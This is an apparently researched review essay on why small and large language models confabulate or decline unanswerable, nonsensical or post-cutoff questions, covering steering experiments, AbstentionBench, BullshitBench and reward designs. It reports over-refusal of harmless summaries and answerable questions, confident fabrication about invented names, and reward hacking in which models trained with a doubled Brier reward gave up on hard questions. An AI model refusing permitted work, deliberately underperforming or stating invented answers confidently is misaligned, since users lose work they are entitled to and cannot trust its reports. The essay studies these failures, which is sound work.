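Some assistants answer by default instead. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested three small instruction-tuned models on ConfabQA, a set of 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. The questions concern well-known facts, obscure facts, or facts from after the training cutoff, the date when a model's training data end. They have real answers, so they generally aren't degenerate inputs, but the models couldn't have learned the answers to many of the post-cutoff questions in training.

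Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B answered 30.0% of the questions correctly, declined 18.8% and got 51.3% wrong. The last column below, calculated from Kazei's counts, gives declined questions as a share of those the model either declined or got wrong.

| Questions | Right | Declined | Wrong | Declined when not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known facts | 89 | 0 | 54 | 0% |
| Obscure facts | 51 | 0 | 102 | 0% |
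| Post-cutoff facts | 95 | 147 | 246 | 37% |

All 147 refusals were responses to questions about post-cutoff facts. Nearly all of these questions name a year, and the refusals typically began "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". The model never refused the other questions, though it gave 156 wrong answers to them. Kazei concludes that the recent date, rather than the model's lack of knowledge, triggered the refusals.

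The cue was not enough by itself, because the model still gave 246 wrong answers to post-cutoff questions. Across all such questions, a classifier that used the model's final hidden state predicted refusals 9.6 percentage points more accurately than one that used only the question's wording. This doesn't necessarily show that the model represents its own ignorance, since the state just before a reply largely determines the reply's first word. Also, 107 of the facts classed as post-cutoff predate the stated cutoff, according to the data set's own dates.

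Kazei then pushed the hidden state in the direction associated with refusal, using 30 post-cutoff questions that Qwen3-1.7B had answered wrongly.

| Push, relative to the size of the hidden state | Reply opens like a refusal | Whole reply is a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 30% |
| 1.8 | 100% | 30% |

Changing the hidden state along this direction made nearly all replies open like refusals, but only about a third were refusals. In the rest, the model opened with a phrase such as "As of 2024" and then answered. Supplying the opening words directly, without changing the hidden state, had about the same effect. The direction therefore controls how the reply starts, and counting refusals by opening words alone would give far too high a number.

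Pushing in the opposite direction turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers but left 93% of correct answers intact. There was little sign that the model would have answered correctly if it had not refused.

Google's Gemma 2 2B was easier to steer. A very large push converted 87% of its wrong answers into refusals, but pushes no larger than the hidden state converted only 30% to 40%. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B hardly needed steering because it already declined 475 of the 487 post-cutoff questions it didn't answer correctly. It also declined 62.9% of a sample of PopQA questions about mostly obscure subjects, while Qwen3-1.7B declined 1.7%.

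The likely reason is a difference in post-training. Llama 3's developers included a stage that generates refusals for questions the model answers confidently but wrongly. Kang and colleagues similarly trained models on "I don't know" labels, which made that the default reply to unfamiliar questions. Kazei writes that the Qwen3 and Gemma reports describe no comparable stage, although Ferrando and colleagues quote the Gemma 2 report as describing data that encourage refusals. The models also differ in many other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of this stage.

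### Predictions for degenerate inputs

Lindsey and colleagues' account can be reduced to a rule of thumb, which is a simplification for making predictions and not a formula from their paper. An assistant declines an input $x$ when

$$c + u(x) - k(x) > a(x).$$

Here $c$ is the default push towards declining, $u(x)$ the extra push from an unfamiliar name, $k(x)$ the suppression caused by recognition, and $a(x)$ the push towards an answer that suits the question, such as the name of a sport. For an assistant with a strong default, this gives the following predictions.

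| Input | Unfamiliarity, $u$ | Recognition, $k$ | Predicted reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented name | High | Low | Declines |
| Incoherent question in familiar terms | Low | High | Answers |
| Sensible question with missing information | Low | High | Answers |
| Under-trained token | Uncertain | Uncertain | Either |

If $c$ is close to zero, as it seems to be in Qwen3-1.7B when a question contains no recent date, the model should usually answer all four. Preference fine-tuning could thus change how often an assistant confabulates by raising or lowering $c$, without affecting recognition. OLMo 3 7B refuses more often at its DPO checkpoint than at its SFT checkpoint, which would fit an increase in $c$, but nobody appears to have measured the relevant features at both checkpoints.

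#### Invented names

In the most direct test, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) asked instruction-tuned models questions in Polish about real and invented athletes, writers, musicians and cities. For each model, Brzezinka trained a classifier to separate real names from invented ones using the hidden state just before the reply. The second column gives the chance that the classifier scored a random real name as more familiar than a random invented one.

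| Model | Real ranked above invented | Declined, real names | Declined, invented names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 93% | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 |
| PLLuM 12B | 90% | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 |
| Qwen3 14B | 86% | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 87% | 533 of 1,200 | 246 of 400 |

All four models had information about whether a name was real, but only Gemma declined, which is strong evidence that a model can register a name as unfamiliar and still invent a biography. Some of the models' information may come from spelling, since a classifier that used only the letters of the names reached 79%. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found a similar split in a test of how well models recognise little-known names. Some models often declined, while others always produced a confident biography.

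Even Gemma fits the prediction only loosely. It declined 62% of the time for invented names, but also 44% of the time for real ones. It declined more than half the time for real people but only 3% of the time for real cities, so whether it declined depended on the type of question as well as on recognition.

Brzezinka also steered Gemma on questions about athletes. Pushing the hidden state towards "unfamiliar" raised the refusal rate for well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing it towards "familiar" lowered the rate for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model then wrote fluent biographies of them. Random pushes of the same size produced garbled text. The test used only 42 athletes of each kind, and the steering direction came from the same athletes, so the measured effects may be too large.

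The rule also predicts that a model will make up an answer more often when a question strongly suggests a type of answer. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four instruction-tuned models on made-up subjects, with 200 questions for each of 15 relations, such as a company's chief executive or a landmark's country. One model put the invented "Tedoso Hall" in the United States, and one assigned the invented star "Bolo-03459" to Scorpius.

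Researchers measured how well a single linear map could turn a model's representation of a subject into its representation of the answer. For real subjects, the map predicted a landmark's country well and a company's chief executive less well. The better the map worked for a relation, the more often the models invented an answer for made-up subjects, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. A simple map may let a model produce a plausible answer without having learned anything about the subject. But this is a correlation, and answers may also be easier to guess for relations with few possible answers. The instruction to answer "with a single short phrase" could also have discouraged the models from declining to answer.

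The correlation was 0.81 in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, so the tendency to invent answers more readily for some relations than for others seems to predate post-training, at least in that model.

Parts of an invented name can also suggest an answer. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) found that models declined questions about unknown people much less often when their training data contained a strong but spurious correlation between names and attributes. This may explain some replies about the "Delta Air train crash", an invented event whose parts are familiar.

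#### Familiar terms

The prediction is the opposite for incoherent questions. "Fiduciary" and "board resolution" are familiar terms, so a question about the "fiduciary intensity" of a resolution's paragraphs should suppress the default, much as Karpathy's name did. The same should happen when a question about prednisone leaves out the dog's weight. No published experiment seems to have measured the recognition features on either kind of input.

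The closest evidence concerns real subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates wrong answers that draw on a model's associations with the subject from those that don't. A model fine-tuned to decline 1,000 questions it had got wrong without using such associations declined only 28% of the questions it had got wrong by using them. Training directly on questions of the latter kind raised the figure only to 33%. If models respond similarly to nonsense written in familiar terms, a few examples of declining obscure names won't teach them to decline it.

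An assistant may also decline for reasons other than failing to recognise a name. The "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are also active when the assistant questions a premise, so a model could learn to detect a faulty question even when it recognises every word. Behavioural tests can measure how often assistants decline nonsense, but not which of these mechanisms is responsible.

#### Under-trained tokens

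An under-trained token could leave the default in place, because its barely trained embedding should not activate the features of any known name. But the unfamiliar-name features may not activate either. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, they depend partly on a general feature for first names, and the token may not resemble a name. If its embedding resembles that of something familiar, the model may answer about that. This would fit text-davinci-003's reply about curry when it received "TheNitrome" as a single token.

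None of these studies tested glitch tokens. Brzezinka's random pushes are a distant comparison because they also put meaningless numbers into the model. They never produced a refusal in Polish, even for unfamiliar athletes whom Gemma usually declined to discuss, and at high doses all the output was garbled. Garbling was also the most common failure when Li and colleagues asked assistants to repeat glitch tokens. But Brzezinka changed the hidden state at every position, while a glitch token directly changes only one, so the rest of the prompt might still make the model decline.

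## Whether fine-tuned models decline unanswerable and nonsensical questions

If recognising a name suppresses an assistant's habit of declining, the assistant should decline many questions about invented names but answer nonsense made of familiar words. Behavioural tests can check such predictions without looking inside the model. In one test that covers separate training stages, the preference stage made models decline unanswerable questions more often.

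### AbstentionBench by training stage

AbstentionBench combines 20 data sets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively, along with answerable questions for comparison. Kirichenko and colleagues sorted them into six scenarios. Some questions have no known answer, such as which country will host the 2050 Olympics. Others contain a false premise, concern events too recent for the training data, ask for an opinion, leave the user's intention unclear, or omit information needed for the answer.

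Only some of these inputs are degenerate, namely the questions with missing information and the strings in a subset labelled "incomprehensible". One such string is "doable computer circle forest". OLMo 7B Instruct replied that a Doable Computer Circle Forest, or DCCF, is a virtual interface for controlling applications in natural language. A question about the Olympics is different, because the model may have learned a lot about the subject and only has to avoid false certainty.

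The most useful results for the claim about training stages come from the Tülu 3 checkpoints, which at each size were all trained from the same Llama 3.1 base model. The table gives their abstention recall and accuracy on the answerable questions, both averaged over all the data sets.

| Checkpoint | Recall, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Recall, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
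| SFT | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| DPO | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| RLVR | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 |

DPO raised recall by 10 points at both sizes, more than any other stage. This is the clearest evidence against the frequency claim, at least for preference data like Tülu's. SFT raised recall only in the larger model, and RLVR lowered it slightly at both sizes. Llama 3.1 Instruct, which combines SFT and DPO, also abstained more than its base model, with a recall of 0.66 at 8B and 0.64 at 70B.

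Format doesn't confound the comparison between the SFT and DPO checkpoints, since both models received the questions in a chat template. But some of DPO's gain may not come from better recognition of unanswerable questions. Seven of the 30 subsets in AbstentionBench come from CoCoNot, which also supplied some of Tülu's training prompts. Kirichenko and colleagues also count a reply to an opinion question as an abstention if it presents several points of view, so a preference for balanced, thorough answers could raise recall. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Its prompt indicated when a question called for abstention, which may have inflated recall for every model. With such a judge, RLVR's drop of one or two points could come from a change in how the model phrases its caveats.

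At 8B, Tülu's post-training lowered recall on questions with missing information, with a sharp drop during SFT. Recall tended to rise in the other scenarios, but questions with missing information make up 12 of the 30 subsets, which probably explains why SFT left the overall average almost unchanged. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few prompts with missing information. That fits the argument from imitation, since a model trained only on complete questions and their answers gets no example of asking for a missing number.

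Models do sometimes notice missing information, however. When Kirichenko and colleagues removed the context from questions, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct abstained on 91% of school mathematics problems, 70% of harder mathematics questions and 53% of graduate-level science questions. But some models almost never abstained on medical exam questions that lacked the patient's details. A mathematics problem without its numbers is obviously incomplete, while a medical question with plausible options may still look answerable. The prediction that familiar terms lead an assistant to answer is therefore too simple for questions with missing context.

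The same model abstained on only 53% of questions with false premises, its lowest rate for any scenario. Size made little difference, as recall was 0.66 for Llama 3.1 Instruct at 8B, 0.64 at 70B and 0.68 at 405B. The best of the 20 models, Qwen2.5 32B, reached 0.71. (None of the models is newer than early 2025, so these levels say little about current assistants. The comparison between training stages doesn't depend on the models being current.)

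### Training for reasoning

After seeing RLVR's effect on Tülu, Kirichenko and colleagues tested models trained much more heavily in reasoning, which write out long chains of working before they answer. They compared two of these with the instruction-tuned models on which they were based.

| Starting model | Recall | Reasoning model | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.66 | DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 0.46 |
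| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 0.71 | s1.1 32B | 0.43 |

The paper gives the average drop in recall as 24%, but its figures show a drop of 24 percentage points, or about 35% in relative terms. Accuracy on answerable questions rose by 3 points in the Llama pair and 5 in the Qwen pair. The developers trained both reasoning models to imitate written-out reasoning, so preference fine-tuning did not cause the drop in recall.

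The working often expresses doubt that is missing from the final answer. One mathematics question asked how fast the top of a ladder slides down when it is 3 metres above the ground, but left out the ladder's length and every other detail. In its working, s1.1 wrote that the length was missing, then tried lengths of 5 and 6 metres and attempted to work backwards from the four options. It gave $6\sqrt{2}$ metres per second as its final answer, without any caveat.

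The test format may have encouraged s1.1 to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues added the words "Final Answer:" after the model's reasoning, and an answer follows those words more naturally than a request for more information does. They did not add them for the original Qwen model, so part of the 28-point drop may come from the format rather than the training.

Letting s1.1 reason for longer didn't increase abstention either. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised the limit on its reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens, accuracy improved while abstention stayed level or declined. But OpenAI's o1, another reasoning model, had an overall recall of 0.66, the same as Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. On the incomplete science questions, its recall was 0.63 at low reasoning effort, 0.78 at medium and 0.60 at high. Training for reasoning can clearly reduce abstention, but two model pairs and one commercial model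 with inconsistent results are too little evidence that it always does.

A long system prompt that told models to question nonsensical or incomplete requests recovered some of the loss. Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more with this prompt, and it rarely made them decline answerable questions. A low abstention rate can therefore reflect a habit of answering as well as a failure to detect the problem.

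### Abstention that doesn't depend on the question

Abstaining more often is an improvement only if the model declines the right questions. Becker and colleagues' rewritten examples made a model decline more of the unanswerable questions in UnknownBench, but also more of the answerable ones. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, found that a small change to the prompt can have a similar effect.

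Three commercial models answered 1,000 logic questions, each asking whether a conclusion was true or false given some premises. Every question had a definite answer. (A later revision of the paper uses the 2026 models DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.) When the prompt also offered "Unknown" as an option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and their average accuracy fell from 79.4% to 59.5%. On ordinary multiple-choice exams, the extra option lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

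Ling and colleagues call this abstention inflation and argue that models have learned to imitate the surface pattern of abstaining. As evidence, they report that replacing "Unknown" as the third option with a random word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", changed the rate at which models chose that option by at most 6.2 points. One model's output described its choice of "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

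Even under this explanation, the models may have been unsure and used the only option that could express it. If a question offers "True", "False" and a third word, the third word can hardly mean anything except that neither of the others applies. Choosing a random word in that position shows that models infer what an option is for, but it doesn't show that their uncertainty is fake.

A second experiment helps to separate the two readings. Ling and colleagues took the questions on which the models had abstained and asked them again without the extra option. The models answered 66.1% correctly, where guessing would give 50%. If a model either has the answer or guesses, the share $k$ for which it has the answer satisfies

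$$k + \frac{1-k}{2} = 0.661, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k \approx 0.32.$$

About a third of the abstentions therefore withheld an answer the model could work out. In the other two thirds, the model would have been guessing, so abstaining was reasonable. By this estimate, about half of the right answers the models gave up by abstaining would have been lucky guesses. In an extreme case, GPT-5.4-nano chose "Unknown" 69.4% of the time on one of the two data sets, but when forced to answer those questions it was right only 52.5% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

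The models also chose "Unknown" for 85.1% of the questions where it was correct, so although they chose it too often, they were far from choosing it blindly.

Ling and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 4 at four sizes to find where unnecessary abstentions come from. In the two smallest, instruction tuning raised both accuracy and the number of unnecessary abstentions. In the two largest, the difference in abstention mostly disappeared. They also examined three versions of OLMo 3 7B with the logit lens. Adding "Unknown" to the prompt as an answer option raised its log-probability at the last layer by 11.7 in the SFT version, 5.4 in the base model and 0.6 in a version trained from the base model with reinforcement learning alone.

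These results suggest that SFT is the main source, although the base model already had some of the tendency. They don't show what preference fine-tuning contributes, because Ling and colleagues didn't test a DPO checkpoint. The questions were also answerable, so the study is evidence about unnecessary abstention, not responses to degenerate inputs.

#### Questions that an image can't answer

The effect of preference methods is easier to see in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) tested three models that process images and text on 900 questions about 176 images. The images lacked the evidence to answer the questions, which contained a false premise, needed context from outside the picture, were too vague, or asked for a subjective judgement. These are similar to questions with missing information, except that the missing part is visual.

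They compared SFT and DPO with two other preference methods, ORPO and SimPO, using 10,000 training examples. ORPO combines imitation of the preferred answer with a preference term. SimPO, like DPO, learns from the contrast between preferred and rejected answers, but it doesn't need a frozen reference model. The table shows how often each version refused when the prompt contained only the image and the question.

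| Model | Unmodified | SFT | ORPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | 87.7% | 83.9% | 40.4% | 20.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | 90.3% | 87.3% | 31.1% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | 94.9% | 94.2% | 88.7% | 38.9% |

Every method increased refusals. The two methods that involve imitation raised the refusal rate above 80% in all three models, while DPO had a large effect on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a small one on InternVL3-8B. Preference fine-tuning can teach a model to decline when the training data favour declining, but the effect varies greatly between models. Because the training examples targeted this behaviour, the results don't show how ordinary preference data would affect refusals. All three models had already been through post-training.

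Many of the new refusals contained refusal language but also attempted an answer. Suresh and colleagues used a judge model to identify these mixed replies, which reached 30.8% for InternVL3-2B after SFT and 33.2% after ORPO, and 24.1% for Qwen after DPO. A reply that says the picture doesn't show where a man works, and then suggests a bank, could count as a refusal even though it still confabulates.

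It is also unclear how well these models distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. None of them refused to describe an image, and their scores on a general exam hardly changed. But a request for a description is much easier to recognise as answerable than a question about a specific detail that the image shows.

The unmodified models were sensitive to instructions too. Telling them to refuse when the image lacks evidence raised refusals by 19 to 45 points. Moving an instruction from before the question to after it changed whether the model answered or refused in 14% to 24% of cases, for the same image and question. A refusal rate measured with one prompt is therefore a rough estimate of how a model behaves.

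### False premises and an on-device model

Some fine-tuned assistants still answer most questions they should reject. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited Apple's on-device language model, which has about 3 billion parameters and is available to app developers. They gave it 110 questions with false premises, including some about properties of things that don't exist, and compared it with three open models of similar size.

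| Model | Confident confabulation on false premises | Refusal of harmless summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Apple on-device | 69.1% | 18.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 26.4% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.7% | 0% |
| Ministral 3B | 7.3% | 0% |

Apple's model also refused 57 of 310 harmless requests to summarise emails, news and technical text, and a more permissive setting made no difference. Yet it declined only 0.7% of 150 answerable control questions. A model can therefore refuse too often on some tasks and too rarely on others. The summary refusals may come from safety filters unrelated to whether the model has the information, so counting all refusals together would misrepresent its tendency to confabulate.

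The comparison with the other models is less certain than it looks in the table. An answer counted as confident if the model stated a confidence of at least 80 out of 100. In a separate test of factual questions, Apple's model averaged 98.8 whether it was right or wrong, so the threshold excluded almost none of its answers. It may have excluded false answers that the other models gave with lower stated confidence. Apple's model also had to produce its answers in a fixed structure, while the others ran on a hosted service. These differences could account for some of the 43-point gap between Apple's model and the next-worst model.

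Pandey and colleagues then looked for signs that could warn a user of a wrong answer, comparing right and wrong answers on 15 visible features, including length, hedging and stated confidence. A classifier using all 15 ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 55% of the time, where chance is 50%. Most of these answers were short replies to ordinary factual questions, and 108 were confabulations about false premises.

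Repeated sampling worked much better. Pandey and colleagues drew five answers to each question and replaced the reply with an abstention when the answers disagreed too much. On 76 false-premise questions, confident confabulation fell from 75.0% to 2.6%. However, the strict disagreement threshold left only 28% of factual questions with an answer, though 83% of those answers were right, compared with 43% before.

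This result suggests that a model can word an answer confidently without concentrating probability on it. The model stated near-total confidence in its inventions, but usually invented something different when asked again. A user would see similar assurance in each reply, but comparing repeated samples would show that the model was guessing.

The audit doesn't isolate the effect of any training stage. Pandey and colleagues use "base model" to mean that Apple's model has no add-on for a particular task, not that it has had no post-training. So we can't tell from its high rate of confabulation whether preference fine-tuning caused the confabulation or failed to prevent it.

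### Nonsense in professional language

BullshitBench v2 tests incoherent questions more directly. If familiar words suppress the habit of declining, these should be the hardest degenerate inputs to reject. Besides the question about "fiduciary intensity", the set includes a request to explain "pyloric resonance frequency calibration" in databases, where "pyloric" refers to the outlet of the stomach (quoted in Ashita Orbis' *Benchmarking "Bullshit Detection"*).

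The questions use 13 techniques for producing nonsense. Three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, grade each reply as clear pushback, partial recognition or accepted nonsense. They agree about 80% of the time. Arena reports results for 88 configurations, and one model can appear several times with different amounts of reasoning. The table shows the rate of clear pushback for some of these configurations in early 2026.

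| Developer | Best result | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 91% | Claude Opus 4.1, 43% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5, 78% | |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 with several agents, 67% | Grok 4.20 with one agent, 56% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4, 48% | o3, 26%; GPT-4o-mini, 2% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro, 48% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 37%; Gemma 3 27B, 3% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2, 13% | |
| Baidu | ERNIE 4.5, 4% | |
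| Mistral | Mistral Large, 2% | |

(Arena's figures aren't entirely consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 74% in one place and 79% in another, and the statement that Claude models fill the top 11 places down to 74% doesn't fit with Qwen's 78%.)

The benchmark's latest changelog entry, dated 7 May 2026, covers the chat version of GPT-5.5, which clearly rejected 34 of the 100 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. On an older set of 55 nonsense questions about everyday life, the model clearly rejected only 8 and accepted 27. A model that often rejects nonsense written in a professional style may still accept it in everyday language.

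Most of these assistants probably had some form of preference fine-tuning, so the range from 2% to 91% suggests that the method doesn't by itself determine how a model responds to nonsense. Arena argues that rejecting nonsense is a trainable skill and attributes Anthropic's lead to specific training choices. The jump in scores from Claude Opus 4.1 to the 4.5 and 4.6 models is consistent with this, as are the low scores of some very large models. DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion parameters, scored 13%, while Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion, scored 78%. But developers change many things between models and rarely publish them all. The benchmark also includes no base models, so it can't isolate the effect of preference fine-tuning.

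The results also suggest that rejecting nonsense and declining to discuss unknown names may be separate skills. In Brzezinka's test, Gemma 4 12B often declined questions about invented people, while Qwen3 14B never did. The order reversed on nonsense questions, where Qwen 3.5 did far better than Gemma 3 27B. These models differ in generation and size, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

#### Reasoning about nonsense

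Arena found that extended reasoning made most model families outside Anthropic worse at detecting nonsense. The suggested explanation is that reasoning training rewards models for solving whatever problem they receive, so they use the extra reasoning to build an answer instead of checking the question. This agrees with how s1.1 handled the ladder problem. However, Arena's chart shows only the families that got worse, so we can't tell the average effect from it.

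#### Does the score measure detection?

Ashita Orbis objects that the benchmark mixes the ability to detect nonsense with a style of reply. The best example is the "fiduciary intensity" question, where Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the relevant warning but scored zero for continuing.

The grading rule makes a large difference. GPT-5.5's chat version scores 34% if only clear pushback counts, but 73% if partial challenges also count. AbstentionBench's definition, which accepts caveats, would probably give a figure closer to 73%. Both rules are defensible, because telling a user that a term is non-standard does warn them, but they may well ignore the warning if the response then gives them a scoring scheme for the term.

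Orbis also reports that a model's score correlates strongly with how often it agrees with a top-scoring model (0.965 for Claude Sonnet 4.6). This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if agreement means receiving the same grade, a model graded as clearly pushing back on more questions will almost automatically agree more often with one that gets that grade on 91 out of 100. The correlation would therefore be high even if the benchmark measured detection perfectly.

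All 100 questions in the benchmark are nonsense, so a model that rejected every unusual question, even sensible ones, would get full marks. One of the judges is Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is also the top-ranked model. The judges agree often enough that bias in one of them is unlikely to explain its 43-point lead over GPT-5.4, but such bias could affect smaller differences.

### More abstentions and more confident errors

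In AbstentionBench, Tülu 3 8B's abstention recall rose from 0.43 at the SFT checkpoint to 0.53 at the DPO checkpoint. Huang and colleagues found that its confident errors on factual questions rose from 258 to 621 between the same checkpoints. DPO thus seems to have made the model decline more often and become more confident in its wrong answers.

The two results are compatible, because a model can confabulate less often but more confidently. The following table illustrates this with **invented counts** for 1,000 questions about things that don't exist, so every specific answer is false. Answers count as confident if they reach the 0.95 threshold.

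| Hypothetical model | Declined | Less confident false answers | Confident false answers | Confident share of false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 300 | 680 | 20 | 3% |
| Tuned, declines more | 600 | 380 | 20 | 5% |
| Tuned, declines more and is surer | 600 | 240 | 160 | 40% |

Both tuned models have twice the base model's abstention recall and give 300 fewer false answers. In the second row, the only change is that the model declines some questions that the base model answered without much confidence. The confident share rises from 3% to 5% because fewer uncertain answers remain. In the third row, training has also concentrated probability on the answers the model still gives, and confident errors rise from 20 to 160.

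Declining more often can raise the share of errors that are confident, but not the number of confident errors. Huang and colleagues found that this number rose at every post-training stage of Tülu 3, so some other change must have raised the probabilities of the wrong answers or replaced uncertain wrong answers with more confident ones. However, their questions had real answers, and neither they nor Kirichenko and colleagues counted both abstentions and confident errors on the same unanswerable questions. The third row is therefore a possible but unmeasured description of how preference fine-tuning affects answers about invented names.

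Research on model internals makes it plausible that preference fine-tuning can strengthen both the tendency to decline and the tendency to answer directly, because the features that favour declining are separate from the gap between one possible answer and another, which the DPO loss can widen. This could happen if the preference data contain some preferred refusals and many preferred direct answers. Whether the model recognises a name would then determine whether it answers or declines.

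The tuned model in the third row is safer than the base model for someone who reads every reply. It is riskier for a developer who shows users only the answers that reach the threshold, because those users would see eight times as many false answers.

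## Training that rewards admitting ignorance

Tülu 3 declined unanswerable questions more often after DPO and slightly less often after RLVR, but the training data changed along with the method. A cleaner test keeps the model, questions and algorithm the same and changes only the reward. If abstention appears or disappears, the cause is the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### One algorithm, two rewards

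*TruthRL* (2025) compared two rewards using GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several replies to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The first reward scored "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, and abstention quickly fell almost to zero. The second gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which preserved abstention. It also raised abstention on one group of questions and lowered it on another, so the model didn't simply learn to decline everything.

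Suppose the model gives four replies about an invented train crash, three with made-up locations and one saying "I don't know". Under the first reward, all four score the same, so training reinforces none of them. Under the second, the average score is −0.75, so "I don't know" scores 0.75 above average and each made-up location scores 0.25 below.

The first reward therefore doesn't directly teach a model to invent crash locations. The habit of making things up has to carry over from questions that have answers, as with ordinary benchmark grading.

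This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can either remove or preserve abstention. However, the rewards depended on correctness, so the experiment doesn't show whether training with a reward model fitted to human preferences would remove or preserve it.

### Rewards for honest confidence

Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 make answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 50%. A proper scoring rule avoids choosing a single threshold. The model states a confidence $c$ with its answer, and its expected score is best when $c$ matches its real chance of being right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* combined the Brier score with a reward for correctness:

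$$R(c) = \begin{cases} 1-(1-c)^2 & \text{if the answer is right,} \\ -c^2 & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

If the answer is wrong, a stated confidence of 95% costs about 0.90 points and one of 50% costs only 0.25. If it is right, the two reports earn 0.9975 and 0.75. Claiming 95% instead of 50% thus gains about 0.25 points when the answer is right and loses about 0.65 when it is wrong, so it pays only if the chance of being right is above 72.5%. For a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

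$$p\,[1-(1-c)^2] - (1-p)\,c^2 = 2pc - c^2,$$

which is highest at $c=p$.

This reward is closely related to the grading formula that Kalai and colleagues proposed, in which a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives it by averaging over all thresholds $t$ instead of picking one. Suppose the model answers whenever its confidence exceeds $t$, and each threshold has the weight $2(1-t)$. The totals for a right and a wrong answer are then

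$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-c)^2, \qquad -\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -c^2.$$

This reward requires checking whether the answer is right, whereas PPO-M and PPO-C treat an answer as correct if a judge or reward model rates it highly.

For an invented name, $p$ is zero, so a model scores best by reporting zero confidence. But a model that makes up a location and gives it 0% confidence scores no worse than one that declines to answer. The rule rewards accurate confidence rather than abstention, so it helps only users who see the confidence and take it into account.

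#### From overconfident to underconfident

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, compared a range of such rewards. They trained three small instruction-tuned models, from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 families, on mathematics problems and on HotpotQA, where the model answers questions from supplied sources. They ordered the rewards by how confident each should, in theory, leave a model. A reward for correctness alone was at the overconfident end, the Brier-based reward above was in the middle, and a hybrid of Brier and logarithmic scores was at the underconfident end.

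The results mostly followed this order, and the models trained for correctness alone were the most overconfident. The main exception was Qwen 3 on harder mathematics, where many answers had an invalid format. In the mathematics test that Tan and colleagues plot in detail, the Brier-based and hybrid rewards both produced well-calibrated models.

A reward for correctness alone is the same however confident the model is, so training may have left in place whatever overconfidence the models started with. This matters for the stage claim, because the reward may not have created the overconfidence seen after training.

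Some rewards that penalize miscalibration backfire. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B on a version of HotpotQA with two of the sources removed at random.

| Reward | Right answer | Wrong answer | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | $1$ | $0$ | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier | $1-(1-c)^2$ | $-c^2$ | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier | $1-2(1-c)^2$ | $-2c^2$ | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
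| Brier only | $-(1-c)^2$ | $-c^2$ | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the Brier score alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving a useless answer with zero confidence, and the model trained this way did so. Doubling the Brier term makes the best expected reward for an honest attempt $p(2p-1)$, which is negative when the chance $p$ of being correct is below one half. Deliberately failing with zero confidence gives a reward of 0, so a model does better by giving up on hard questions. Accuracy fell most on those questions, and some models replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

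Tan and colleagues call this reward hacking because the questions had answers. The same reply would be ideal if the question were about an invented name. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model that lacks information should say so with full confidence or speculate with almost no confidence.

### Abstain-R1

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) directly rewarded the model for abstaining and for explaining what is missing. Their unanswerable questions omit a condition, contain a false premise or ask for something nobody knows. In one example, the model has to find $x^2+y$ when the problem never defines $y$.

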